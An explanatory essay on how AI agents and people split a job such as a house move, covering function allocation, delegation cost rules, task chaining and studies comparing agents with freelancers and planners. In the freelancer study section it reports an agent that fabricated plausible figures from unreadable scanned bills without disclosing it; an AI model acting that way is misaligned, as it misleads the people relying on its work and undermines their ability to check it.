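# How AI agents and people divide a job: planning by agents, physical work and local judgement by people

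## The claim, and the ideas needed to judge it

In hybrid task execution, AI agents carry out some steps of a job and people carry out the others. An AI agent here means a language-model system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as email, payments, calendars and code. Moving house is a typical case. An agent can find a moving company and notify the electricity supplier, but people have to wrap the plates and carry the sofa downstairs.

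*EpochX* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a household move to make two claims about jobs shared between agents and people. The marketplace it describes, also called EpochX, comes from a group called QuantaAlpha and lets both people and agents post tasks and take them on. A user wants to change apartments on a given date with as little disruption as possible. Agents turn this request into a plan, book movers and vehicles, split the work by room and priority, handle changes of address and notices to utilities, and revise the plan when new constraints appear. People then pack, carry, clean and set up the new apartment, while the system tracks their progress, supports payment and stores the outcomes for use in later jobs.

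Wang and colleagues conclude that such a job succeeds because agents and people have different roles, and that agents do not fully replace human labour. They consider agents most effective at planning, scheduling, tracking and replanning, and people essential for physical work, judgement in context and adapting to what they find. They also conclude that designers should recognise roles for people beyond asking for the result or making the final decision. People can also be "intermediate workers", whose labour and judgement the result depends on.

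Better robots would weaken the first conclusion but not the second, as long as a person still did any step in the middle of the job. Whether the second conclusion describes such people better than the alternatives is a separate question.

The evidence in the paper is thin for both. Wang and colleagues introduce their three cases as real tasks from the platform, and two of them read like real tasks. In one, the solver made two promotional videos, 58 and 30 seconds long, and received a 50-credit bounty once the requester had approved them. In the other, the requester rejected the first draft of an academic paper on Japan's trade union federation, gave reasons, and later accepted a revision of about 12,000 words. The account of the third case, the move, opens with "Consider" and gives no bounty, acceptance, completion time, cost or failure rate. It also doesn't compare the move with one that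 people organised without agents. The move is best read as a clear statement of a hypothesis. Both documented cases are desk work, so the paper has no documented case of physical work. Wang and colleagues call their evidence "case-based" and leave large-scale evaluation to future work.

### Steps, handoffs and roles

A task graph is a list of the steps in a job, with arrows showing which steps must finish before others can start. In a house move, somebody has to take the bed apart before anyone can load it, and the bedroom has to be empty before a cleaner can do the floor. The change of address depends only on the date and the new address, so an agent can handle it well before the move.

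Wang and colleagues describe the splitting of a job formally. In slightly simplified notation, a participant p₀ claims a task and breaks it into a plan π = {t₁, t₂, …, tₙ}. Other participants can then claim the subtasks, and everyone who works on the job belongs to the set

M = {p₀} ∪ {pᵢ : tᵢ is in π and pᵢ claims tᵢ}.

Any participant in this formula may be a person or an agent. A person could lead the move and give subtasks to agents, so the platform's rules don't require the arrangement in the example, where agents plan and people carry. That arrangement rests on a belief about what each does well. The plan π is a plain set, with no order or durations. Wang and colleagues mention a task graph when they describe the move, but the graph they define mathematically links reusable skills and records to the earlier ones they grew out of. It has no arrow from "empty the bedroom" to "clean the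 bedroom". Both the plan and the graph therefore leave out the dependencies between tasks, although Wang and colleagues say a move is difficult because interdependent activities must be organised under time pressure.

A handoff is the passing of a step, with the information it needs, between an agent and a person or between two people. For example, the agent gives the van crew an address, an arrival time and a list of what to move. The agent also needs information back from the crew. If the lift is out of order, the agent can start replanning (changing the remaining steps, their order or their times) only after somebody reports it. People can solve some problems without the agent. A mover who takes a door off its hinges to get the sofa through is using local judgement, which means deciding on the spot from facts that the plan does not contain.

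The same move can illustrate the three roles a person may have:

- The **end user** sets the goal and receives the result. Here that is the tenant who wants to be in the new apartment by a certain date.
- A **final approver** accepts or rejects what an agent proposes or delivers, but does none of the steps. If the tenant's employer is paying, this could be a manager who signs off the moving company's quote.
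- An **intermediate worker** does one or more steps in the middle of a job that an agent coordinates, and later steps depend on the result. A packer is one. If she labels the boxes badly, the people unpacking at the other end will lose time, however good the plan was.

The roles depend on the particular job, not on the kind of person. A tenant who packs her own kitchen is both the end user and an intermediate worker, so the agent's schedule has to allow for how fast she packs.

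### Older ideas about who does what

In 1951, long before there were AI agents, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control in which he and nine co-authors asked how to divide responsibility between people and machines. Their answer included a list of eleven statements comparing human and machine abilities. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) treats this list as the start of research on function allocation, the question of which functions in a system should go to a person and which to a machine. The list follows in shortened form.

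| People appeared better at | The machines of 1951 appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
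| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Much of the EpochX example fits this table. Keeping track of movers, utilities and dates means doing many things at once, and the people on the ground improvise and judge. The lifting does not fit, because Fitts and his co-authors put great force on the machine side, but people carry the wardrobe in the move. Machines that could lift it are easy to find, but getting it round an unmeasured bend in a staircase takes perception and improvisation as well as strength. A step such as "carry the wardrobe" therefore mixes abilities from both columns, and a designer cannot allocate it just by looking it up.

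The list came with the caveat that future machines could not be foreseen. De Winter and Dodou collect later objections that the list is static, that it leaves out motivation, training and the organisation around the work, and that people and machines complement each other and so should not be compared item by item. The most far-reaching objection came from Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who argued that the list relies on a "substitution myth". In their view, a machine that takes over a human function also changes the work that remains and gives people new strengths and weaknesses, often ones that nobody expected. For instance, if an agent replaces the dispatcher at a moving company, the crew may lose the person they used to ring when a street was closed.

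De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a simple theory of what designers do. They think it captures the most important regularity in automation, which is that designers automate a function when a machine does it better than people. This is a modest defence, because the list may predict who will get each step without showing that a job divided that way will go well.

Fitts and his co-authors also doubted that people make good monitors of automatic equipment, because long periods of inactivity leave them bored and inattentive. They preferred to have machines check people. Their doubt applies to any plan that uses people mainly as final approvers.

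Carrying a wardrobe is harder to automate than booking a van, and the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known explanation for this kind of difference. According to *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), programs that only reasoned were doing their work about as well as college freshmen by the early 1970s, while the best programs for controlling robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon University had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but roboticists could build only a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain are highly efficient at it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not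 very good at it in absolute terms, but they hadn't noticed because they had no better reasoners to compare themselves with.

This pattern is called Moravec's paradox, and it is the usual reason for expecting agents to plan while people do the physical work. Moravec thought this arrangement would be temporary. He expected the first general-purpose robots between about 2000 and 2010, thought they might clean bathrooms, and thought much later generations could replace people in every essential task. His dates for the first robots were too early, but his argument was about the order in which machines would gain abilities, and it does not support the idea that physical work will always need people.

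Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, takes a weak reading of the paradox, which is that how hard a task is for people is at best loosely related to how hard it is for AI. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but easily draw boxes around the cats in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at drawing the boxes until the 2010s. The strong reading is that what is easy for people is hard for AI, and vice versa.

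The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the strong reading in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. He argues that nobody has ever tested it, and that it seems true because of which tasks researchers choose to discuss. Some tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe, are easy for both people and computers, and others, such as predicting stock prices, are hard for both. Researchers find neither kind very interesting and set them aside. The remaining tasks are easy for one side and hard for the other, so difficulty for people and difficulty for computers appear negatively related, whatever the full set of tasks looks like. He also points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012 and 2013. Confidence that robotics will stay hard may be similarly misplaced.

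This criticism does not refute Erdil's weak reading, which is enough to explain why planning a schedule and climbing a staircase might call for different workers today. The weak reading can't be used to predict how long that will last. Evidence for the first EpochX conclusion has to come from what current agents and robots can do at each step of a job.

### People inside a program, and software as a manager

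The second conclusion, about intermediate workers, has a different origin in human computation, where a program assigns people the steps that computers cannot yet do. Von Ahn, in *Human Computation*, gives the example of the ESP Game, an online game whose players described images on the web with keywords. They played because they enjoyed it, some for more than 40 hours a week, and search engines could use the keywords to find images more accurately. In the abstract of another talk, NeurIPS's *Human Computation*, he describes treating human brains as "processors in a distributed system", each doing a small part of a massive computation. The approach spread quickly, and researchers had no adequate framework for comparing new systems with older ones, so Quinn and Bederson wrote a survey, *Human Computation*.

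A player in the ESP Game is already in the middle of the job. She did not set the goal, she approves nothing, and the search engine depends on her answer. She resembles a packer in this, but her step is small and the same every time, and she needs to know nothing about the rest of the job. A packer, unlike a processor, may have to deal with a staircase and can refuse work.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) found in *Working with Machines* that Uber and Lyft drivers do refuse work. They introduced the term algorithmic management for software that takes over functions of a manager, along with the institutional arrangements that support it. More broadly, the term means using software to assign, time, monitor or evaluate people's work. They mention warehouse workers and Starbucks baristas among the people whose work software already helped to organise. Uber and Lyft's software offered each driver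 a passenger, usually one nearby, and gave the driver 15 seconds to accept. It displayed a map of high-price areas to draw drivers there. It also recorded passengers' ratings and the share of requests each driver accepted, and a driver with low figures could lose access to the platform.

Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 drivers and 12 passengers, and read drivers' posts in online forums. Whether drivers cooperated depended partly on whether an assignment made sense to them. One driver, who was more than ten minutes away from a passenger and believed that three other drivers were waiting close by, took the request for a mistake and declined it. Another had sometimes driven as far as 17 miles for a pickup, believing that no other driver was closer. The app didn't explain either kind of assignment. The interviews show that people managed by software compare its instructions with what they know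 about the situation and sometimes act on their own view, but 21 volunteers, nearly all of them part-time drivers, are too few to establish how common such refusals were.

### What language-model agents add

In both of these older systems, programmers had defined the job in advance. Players of the ESP Game supplied only keywords. Uber's software handled one kind of job, driving a passenger from one place to another, and its engineers knew every type of step before the first driver signed up. A company that wanted software to coordinate household moves would have had to write a different program.

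A language-model agent can plan a job from a one-sentence request. According to Wang and colleagues, agents can interpret a goal, break it down, use external tools and coordinate with people or other agents. A user can ask for a move this week and a school fair the next, and the agent will draw up the steps for each, although nobody has programmed either job in advance. The EpochX example differs from the older idea because the software now produces the plan as well as running it.

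It also leaves the people in the middle with less experience to draw on. The drivers in Lee and colleagues' study had been working for about five months on average, and they used forums to work out together how the software behaved. A packer hired for one afternoon has no such history, because the plan on her phone may be the only one of its kind. If the agent has left out a step or given her one she cannot do, she may be the first to find out.

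## Deciding which steps go to the agent and which to people

Before the packing starts, somebody has to decide which steps of a move the agent will do and which it will leave to people. The agent may decide this while drawing up the plan, or the tenant may decide. Either way, the job first has to be split into steps that each suit one or the other. "Get the flat packed and tell everyone the new address" should be two steps, because an agent can send out the address but a person has to do the packing.

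*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a design proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests a rule for how far to split the job, called contract-first decomposition. A person or agent should hand out a task only if somebody can verify its result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the planner splits the task again, until every piece matches an available check. In software the check may be an automated test. In a move it is usually simpler. For example, the planner could replace "sort out the electricity", which has no clear end point, with "get a confirmation from the supplier with the right address, meter number and start date".

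Some tasks, such as "make the living room feel like home", remain a matter of taste however finely the planner divides them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that highly subjective tasks typically need a person to supply the preferences, with several rounds of feedback.

Once the steps are small enough, the planner can ask who can do each one, who has the information, who has the authority, and how serious a mistake would be.

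Many steps can be assigned by ability alone. A language-model agent cannot carry a wardrobe, for example. Who has the necessary information also matters, but this is easier to overlook. An agent can compare the width of a sofa with the width of a staircase, but only a person on the stairs can find out that the banister sticks out. Sharing information with the agent can also expose more than the step requires, as when the tenant opens her whole inbox so that the agent can find her account numbers. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, recommends delegating tasks that are well understood and self-contained. Where the knowledge is still in an expert's head, he recommends that she use short prompts and compare each answer with her own judgement.

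An agent may be capable of a step but ruled out because it lacks the authority to do it. A landlord may accept notice only from the tenant, and an agent with her card details could pay a deposit she never agreed to. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish how serious a failure would be from whether it could be undone. Sending an email can't be undone, unlike drafting one, so a planner might have the agent write the draft and a person send it.

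The planner then marks certain steps for people. People cost more than agents and are slower, so these steps can delay all the steps that follow. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the planner to draw up several ways of splitting the job, get estimates of success, cost and duration for each, and keep the rejected versions in case circumstances change.

### A cost rule

For steps that either side could do, the choice comes down to money. Let A be the cost of running the agent, C the cost of checking its result, p the chance that it fails, R the cost of repairing a failure, and W the cost of having a person do the step. The agent should get the step if

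A + C + pR < W.

Two invented cases come out very differently.

| Step | Agent | Checking | Failure × repair | Total with agent | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferring the utilities | $1 | $2.50 | 0.1 × $30 = $3 | $6.50 | $30 |
| Judging from photos whether the sofa fits the stairs | $0.50 | none | 0.3 × $200 = $60 | $60.50 | $15 |

In the utilities case, the tenant would otherwise pay someone $30 to phone the electricity, gas and water companies. The agent does it for $1, someone spends a few minutes reading the confirmations, and one time in ten a person has to do the whole job anyway. In the sofa case, it would cost $15 to have a person measure with a tape. The agent is wrong three times in ten, and nobody checks its answer. When it is wrong, the crew gets stuck on the landing with a sofa that won't turn the corner, which costs $200 in waiting time and a second trip.

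For the utilities, a person becomes cheaper than the agent only if the agent fails more than 88% of the time. For the sofa, the threshold is about 7%. The thresholds differ because a failed transfer costs little to spot and redo, whereas nobody discovers a wrong answer about the sofa until moving day. The agent's ability has little to do with the difference. Checking the agent's answer about the sofa would not help, because the only reliable check is to measure the stairs, which costs the same $15 as giving the step to the person.

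OpenAI researchers have used much the same arithmetic for office work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take an expert seven hours on average. They estimated what an expert would save by asking a model to do each task, reviewing the result, trying again if it was unsatisfactory, and doing the task unaided if nothing worked. OpenAI's announcement had described its models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that, with review and rework included, GPT-5 made the expert only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Lijo also calculates that a GPT-5 that never failed would have made the expert at most 3.6 times faster, because the expert would still need time to review its work.

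The cost rule rests on a generous assumption, which is that checking catches every failure. Suppose it catches only a share s, and that each missed failure costs L later on. The rule becomes

A + C + p[sR + (1 − s)L] < W.

If the person reading the utility confirmations catches 80% of the failures, and each missed one leads to a $200 emergency reconnection, the agent's total rises from $6.50 to $9.90. A missed failure would have to cost about $1,200 before the $30 phone calls were worth it. W should also include the cost of missed mistakes, since people also ring the wrong supplier and misread tape measures.

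Lijo compares two analysts who use the same model for a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst is 28 minutes faster, but in Lijo's view she has saved nothing yet, because her brief still contains two errors that somebody else will find.

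To work out how much to check, Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of still having missed an error falls exponentially with the time spent looking. Checking is worthwhile only if the agent's error rate is above a threshold, which is the average time it takes to find an error divided by the difference between the time lost to a missed error and the time needed to repair one. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and missing it loses 600, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. As long as the error rate stays above the threshold, a better agent saves time but doesn't reduce the share of results that go out wrong, because a sensible person responds by checking less. In this example, that share stays at about 0.85%. The exact figure depends on the exponential assumption, and with other search curves the share changes as the agent improves.

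To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below that threshold, somebody would have to check 352 of its results in a row and find no errors. A platform that arranges thousands of moves could do this for utility transfers, but a tenant who moves once has to guess the error rate or rely on somebody else's records. Weiss advises people who delegate to an AI system to keep reviewing at least a sample of its output.

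A second agent could reduce the effort of checking, but only if it has an accurate estimate of how often the first agent makes mistakes. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs against company filings. When he told it that the drafting model made mistakes at a tenth of its true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment used one reviewing model with explicit costs in its prompt, so the percentage may not carry over to other set-ups.

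### What a person's time is worth

W is the value of whatever a person would otherwise have done with the time a step takes, rather than her wage. If a packer phones the water company while she is waiting for the van, W is close to zero, but it is high if she makes the call in the last hour before the van leaves.

Economists use the term comparative advantage for the idea that each worker should do the tasks for which they give up the least other work, even if someone else is better at all of them. Suppose an agent can write 60 change-of-address notices or draw up 6 room layouts in an hour, and a person can write 4 notices or draw up 2 layouts. The agent is faster at both, but it gives up 10 notices for each layout, while the person gives up only 2. If the person spends an hour on layouts instead of notices, and the agent spends 20 minutes on notices instead of layouts, they produce the same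 number of layouts and 16 more notices.

Dividing work by comparative advantage works only while the agent's time is scarce. If the tenant can start a second copy of the agent for a few cents and have it draw the layouts, there is no need to save the first copy's time. The method is sound for a fixed set of workers, but it doesn't guarantee that people will keep any particular step or be paid well for it.

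Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, give a different reason why people's time may gain value. The title refers to the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the Challenger space shuttle, and to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model, in which one badly done task spoils the whole product. Gans and Goldfarb assume that the qualities of a job's tasks multiply together, that a worker has fixed hours to divide among the tasks, and that a firm can rent a machine to do any task at a fixed quality.

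*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on Alex Imas's Substack, works through a simple version. There are n identical tasks and h hours, and the quality of a task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. With the constant of proportionality set to one, output is

(h/n)ⁿ

before automation. If machines of quality θ take over k of the tasks, it becomes

θᵏ × (h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

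Suppose a worker divides an eight-hour day equally among four tasks. If the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and output is the product of the four qualities, her output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine takes over one task and does it as well as she did, she has two hours and forty minutes for each of the other three, and output rises to 2 × 2.67³, or about 38. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Ignoring the cost of renting the machine, output would rise as long as the machine's quality was more than about 42% of hers.

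That result looks too good because it assumes that a third more time produces a third more quality. This is plausible for working out how to get a piano down a staircase, but much less so for taping boxes. Whether a mover's time becomes more valuable when an agent does the paperwork therefore depends on whether more attention improves the remaining steps.

Gans and Goldfarb use the model to criticise exposure indices, which score an occupation by adding up the tasks AI could do. When tasks depend on one another, automating one changes how much a firm gains from automating the others. Firms may then adopt several tools at once or none at all, and an index that treats tasks as separate will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

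The same reasoning is less comforting for people with narrow jobs. According to the Substack essay, a firm saves little by automating one of a worker's twenty tasks, because it still has to pay the worker for the other nineteen, but it saves the whole wage when it automates the last one. The essay gives trucking and warehouse work as examples, and a packer who is hired only to pack is in a similar position. If moves become cheaper but people don't move more often, fewer movers will do the work, however productive each one is. Gans adds in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages becomes hard to predict once a firm could credibly automate the whole job.

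Tasks may also depend on each other through what people learn from doing them. In *Workflows and Automation*, Philip Trammell shows that automating the first few tasks in a related group may add little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. For instance, a crew leader who takes the customer's call hears about the grandfather clock. If an agent takes the call, she may still want to ring the customer to learn details like that herself.

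### Handoffs and chains of steps

The cost rule covers each step separately, so it leaves out the cost of handing work from one worker to another. Suppose an agent would save $4 on a step in the middle of a person's work. The person has to explain the current state of the work to the agent, and the agent has to report back in a form she can use. If each handoff costs $3, the $4 saving becomes a $2 loss. Three consecutive steps that save $4 each still need only two handoffs, so giving the agent all three saves $6.

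Tomašev and colleagues make a similar allowance for what they call delegation overhead, which covers negotiating, writing the contract, verifying the result and working out whom to ask. Below a certain level of complexity, this overhead exceeds the value of the task, and whoever has the task should do it themselves. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a professor who wipes the board. A cheaper worker could do it, but finding one mid-lecture and explaining the job would take the professor longer than wiping the board.

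Giving the same worker a long run of steps reduces handoffs, but the longer the run, the less likely the worker is to get every step right. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of ten steps right, and its errors are independent, it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To get all ten right 95% of the time, it would need to be about 99.5% reliable at each step. Checking after each step would catch errors early, but somebody would have to do ten checks.

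Demirer and colleagues model this trade-off. In their model a job is a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or she can prompt an AI system, check the result and repeat until it is right. She can also let the AI do several consecutive steps, which they call a chain, and check only the last result. If one round of prompting and checking takes time t, and the AI succeeds at the steps with independent probabilities q₁ to qₘ, the chain takes an expected time of

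t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ).

They give an example with three steps. The last column below divides the time for one AI attempt by its chance of success.

| Step | Time by hand | One AI attempt, with checking | Chance of success | Expected time with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

Applying comparative advantage to each step separately assigns steps 1 and 2 to the person and step 3 to the AI, for a total time of 35.4. The expected time falls to 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 if the AI does all three steps and the person checks only the end of step 3. This is faster even though the AI fails 70% of the time at step 2 and a person would need only about half as long for that step. Handing step 2 to the person would break the AI's chain of steps, and somebody would again need 25 for step 1.

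The chain succeeds only about one time in four, so the person needs nearly four attempts on average. That is fine when failed attempts are harmless. An agent could estimate the volume of the tenant's furniture, compare vans and draft a booking, and the tenant could reject three bad drafts before accepting the fourth. Repeated attempts are not acceptable for a step like paying the deposit. Demirer and colleagues also assume that checking the last result reveals any earlier error, and that the check takes no longer for a long chain than for a short one. They note that their argument would still hold if each step required a little extra checking. Errors that the final check cannot reveal would weaken the argument more.

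A planner can combine contract-first decomposition, which makes every piece checkable, with chaining, which saves money by skipping checks. Each step produces a result that somebody could check, but the tenant normally looks only at the last one and goes back through the others if it is wrong. The chain should end before any step that nobody can undo.

The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues take two steps that AI does fairly well (8 by hand, 6 per AI attempt, 70% success) and two that it does badly (6 by hand, 3.5 per AI attempt, 30% success). If the two types alternate, the lowest total is 28, with every step done by hand. If the two steps AI does fairly well are next to each other, it can do them as a chain, and the total falls to about 24. The order is fixed in the model, but much of it is flexible in a house move. Booking the van, notifying the bank and transferring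 the utilities can all happen before anyone packs a box, so a planner with a proper task graph can group them into one run for the agent, uninterrupted by packing and carrying.

There is some evidence that people already use AI for runs of adjacent tasks. Demirer and colleagues combined a US government database of occupational tasks with records of which tasks people do with Anthropic's Claude. The runs of AI-assisted tasks were short, averaging 1.45 tasks, but longer than in randomly shuffled versions of the same data. A task was also about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task next to it did, after controls for the type of occupation or activity. The database doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers used a language model to supply it. In a separate catalogue of business processes, where practitioners had recorded the order, people used AI less in workflows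 where the steps suited to AI were more scattered. The occupational data did not show this clearly. Demirer and colleagues stress that all of these findings are associations.

### Agents and freelancers on the same tasks

To apply the cost rule, a planner needs real values for A, p and W. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind EpochX, collected some for desk work in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* They set 16 computer tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. For each task they hired three freelancers with relevant experience, 48 in all, and ran four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

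A recording tool captured the freelancers' keystrokes, mouse actions and screens. Software split each recording wherever the screen changed sharply, and a language model merged related segments and labelled each with its purpose, such as "create the slide deck". The researchers processed the agents' records the same way so they could match the steps of any two workers. People and agents shared 83% of their steps, almost always in the same order. But the agents wrote programs to do nearly everything, including making logos and slides, while people mostly used ordinary applications and looked at the screen.

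Wang and colleagues sort tasks into three levels of programmability:

- **Readily programmable** tasks, such as cleaning a spreadsheet, have a reliable solution in code. They suit agents best.
- **Half programmable** tasks, such as designing a logo, are possible in code but have no direct route there. Wang and colleagues leave open whether agents should get better at programming them or learn to work more as people do.
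- **Less programmable** tasks, such as reading figures from scanned bills, depend on seeing. People were more reliable at these.

The sorting amounts to a Fitts list for desk work, and like the original it describes the machines of its time.

The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', but agents took 88.3% less time on the tasks that both completed. Freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, against $0.94 for OpenHands with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. Under the cost rule, these prices favour trying the agent first even if it often fails. If checking were free and a freelancer redid every failed task, the Claude version could fail 90% of the time and still cost no more than using freelancers for every task.

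Checking took work, though, and some failures were hard to spot. One agent that could not read a set of scanned bills made up plausible numbers and entered them in a spreadsheet without saying so. A missing file is obvious, but somebody has to go back to the bill to find an invented figure. Fabrication therefore increases the work of checking and the number of missed failures, even if p stays the same.

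Wang and colleagues then tried dividing a task. The Manus agent had failed at a piece of data analysis because it could not navigate the folders. When a person collected the files, the agent did the analysis correctly, and together they finished 68.7% faster than a person working alone. The person was an intermediate worker in a job with no physical work, which supports the second EpochX conclusion more than the first. The figure is weak evidence of how much teaming helps in general, because the researchers chose work that the agent had failed and gave the person exactly the step where it had got stuck.

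About a quarter of the freelancers also chose to use AI tools. Those who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who handed over whole tasks were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. The slowdown figure comes from about three people, who may also have been less skilled already.

Even a much larger study may not show which steps to hand over. Lijo reanalysed an experiment by the evaluation group METR, in which experienced programmers worked on 246 software issues, some with early-2025 AI tools and some without. They were on average 19% or 24% slower with AI, depending on how the average is calculated. But each issue was done only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody can compare the two times for the same issue. The data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues.

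The agents in Wang and colleagues' study ran on models from 2025 or earlier, which much stronger ones have since replaced, so the gap in success rates should not be read as current. Even then, how well agents did depended heavily on the kind of work. In GDPval, experts judged 47.6% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, to be as good as a human expert's or better, and OpenAI's models had been improving roughly linearly with each release. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), published the same month, reported that agents could fully automate less than 3% of 240 freelance projects. The results probably differ partly because GDPval's prompts contained all the context a task needed, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. GDPval also left out physical work, tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, and communication between people, which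 make up most of what a moving crew does.

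## Planning and scheduling: what agents do well and where they slip

Once each step has somebody to do it, the agent has to schedule it. The tenant's request, "Get me out of the flat on Friday with as little fuss as possible", gives the agent only a date and a preference. The time for returning the keys is in the lease, the building manager controls the lift, and only the van company knows which vans are free.

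The agent therefore starts by identifying the constraints, the conditions any acceptable schedule has to meet. It can read some in documents and look others up, but it has to ask the tenant whether she owns a piano. It then builds the task graph, estimates how long each step will take, and assigns people and vehicles. The schedule is only a proposal until the agent has booked the lift, the van, the crew and the cleaner. If the van company has nothing before noon, the agent has to move other steps. On the day, it compares people's reports with the schedule.

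### A move that starts at 8:00

Suppose one worker starts packing at 8:00 and needs three hours. Another takes the furniture apart in an hour and a half. When both have finished, they load the van, using a lift the tenant has booked from 11:00 to 13:00. They drive to the new flat, unload and rebuild the beds. A cleaner starts on the old flat as soon as it is empty, and the landlord wants the keys by 18:00.

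The agent finds the starting times by working forwards through the task graph. Each step starts when the last of the steps it depends on has ended. The agent then works backwards from the end of the move to find the latest time each step could start without delaying the finish. The gap between the two times is the step's slack.

| Step | Waits for | Hours | Starts | Ends | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
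| Packing | nothing | 3 | 8:00 | 11:00 | none |
| Taking furniture apart | nothing | 1.5 | 8:00 | 9:30 | 1.5 h |
| Loading | packing, taking furniture apart | 1.5 | 11:00 | 12:30 | none |
| Driving | loading | 0.5 | 12:30 | 13:00 | none |
| Unloading | driving | 1.5 | 13:00 | 14:30 | none |
| Rebuilding beds | unloading | 1 | 14:30 | 15:30 | none |
| Cleaning the old flat | loading | 2 | 12:30 | 14:30 | 0.5 h |
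| Handing over the keys | cleaning | 0.5 | 14:30 | 15:00 | 0.5 h |

The critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, goes from packing through loading, driving and unloading to the beds. It takes 3 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 7.5 hours, so the move ends at 15:30. The chain that ends with the keys takes 7 hours, so the landlord has them by 15:00, three hours before the deadline. The worker who takes the furniture apart could start at 9:30, or take twice as long, without delaying anyone.

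The lift booking leaves less slack in the morning than the slack column shows. Loading should end at 12:30 and the booking ends at 13:00, so if packing overruns by more than half an hour, the crew will lose the lift before they finish loading. With a second packer the boxes might be ready by 9:30, but the move would not end any earlier because the lift isn't available until 11:00. The agent should hire a second packer only if protection against an overrun is worth the wage.

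### Models that write the schedule themselves

A language model can do this calculation in text, much as a person would with pencil and paper. It needs no other software and can interpret a wish such as "not too early". It will probably succeed on a job this small. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Workload Mapping and Scheduling* (2025) tested 21 models on one small problem, described in plain language, of assigning computing jobs to machines. Three found the best possible schedule and twelve came close, even though these models are now old.

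Models have since become good at finding much longer sequences of actions. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 new tasks of eight types, such as delivering packages by truck. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planning program 234, GPT-5 205, and the much older GPT-3.5 none. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, so it was not relying mainly on familiar words.

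These tasks lacked two of the difficulties of a house move. They came in a formal planning language, so nobody had to work out the constraints from a vague request, and their actions had no durations. Any valid plan counted, however long it was. The conventional programs typically needed only seconds on one processor core, whereas the models needed large clusters of specialised chips. This difference hardly matters for a job with eight steps.

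Durations and shared resources make planning harder. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) restates 1,132 standard scheduling problems in ordinary language. They include nurses' rosters, university timetables and projects whose activities compete for the same resources. A program checked each model's schedule against every hard constraint. GPT-5.5 produced a valid schedule for 55.9% of the problems, Gemini 3 Flash for 29.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 8.9%.

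The project problems are the most like a move. Where each activity had a single fixed duration, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 57% of projects with about 30 activities, 23% of those with about 60, and 4% of those with 90 or more. It solved 98% of job-shop problems, in which each job passes through a series of machines in a fixed order. Its valid schedules varied widely in quality. Half came within about 10% of the best known result, but a few were so poor that the average was more than eight times the best known figure.

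Wording also affected success rates. On 470 of the problems, Sharma and Sharma compared plain descriptions with versions that changed the names, phrasing and order of constraints. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 84.0% to 61.5% on the changed versions, although the underlying problems were identical. A tenant doesn't know which wording works best for the model, so it is safer for the agent to rewrite her request in a fixed form first.

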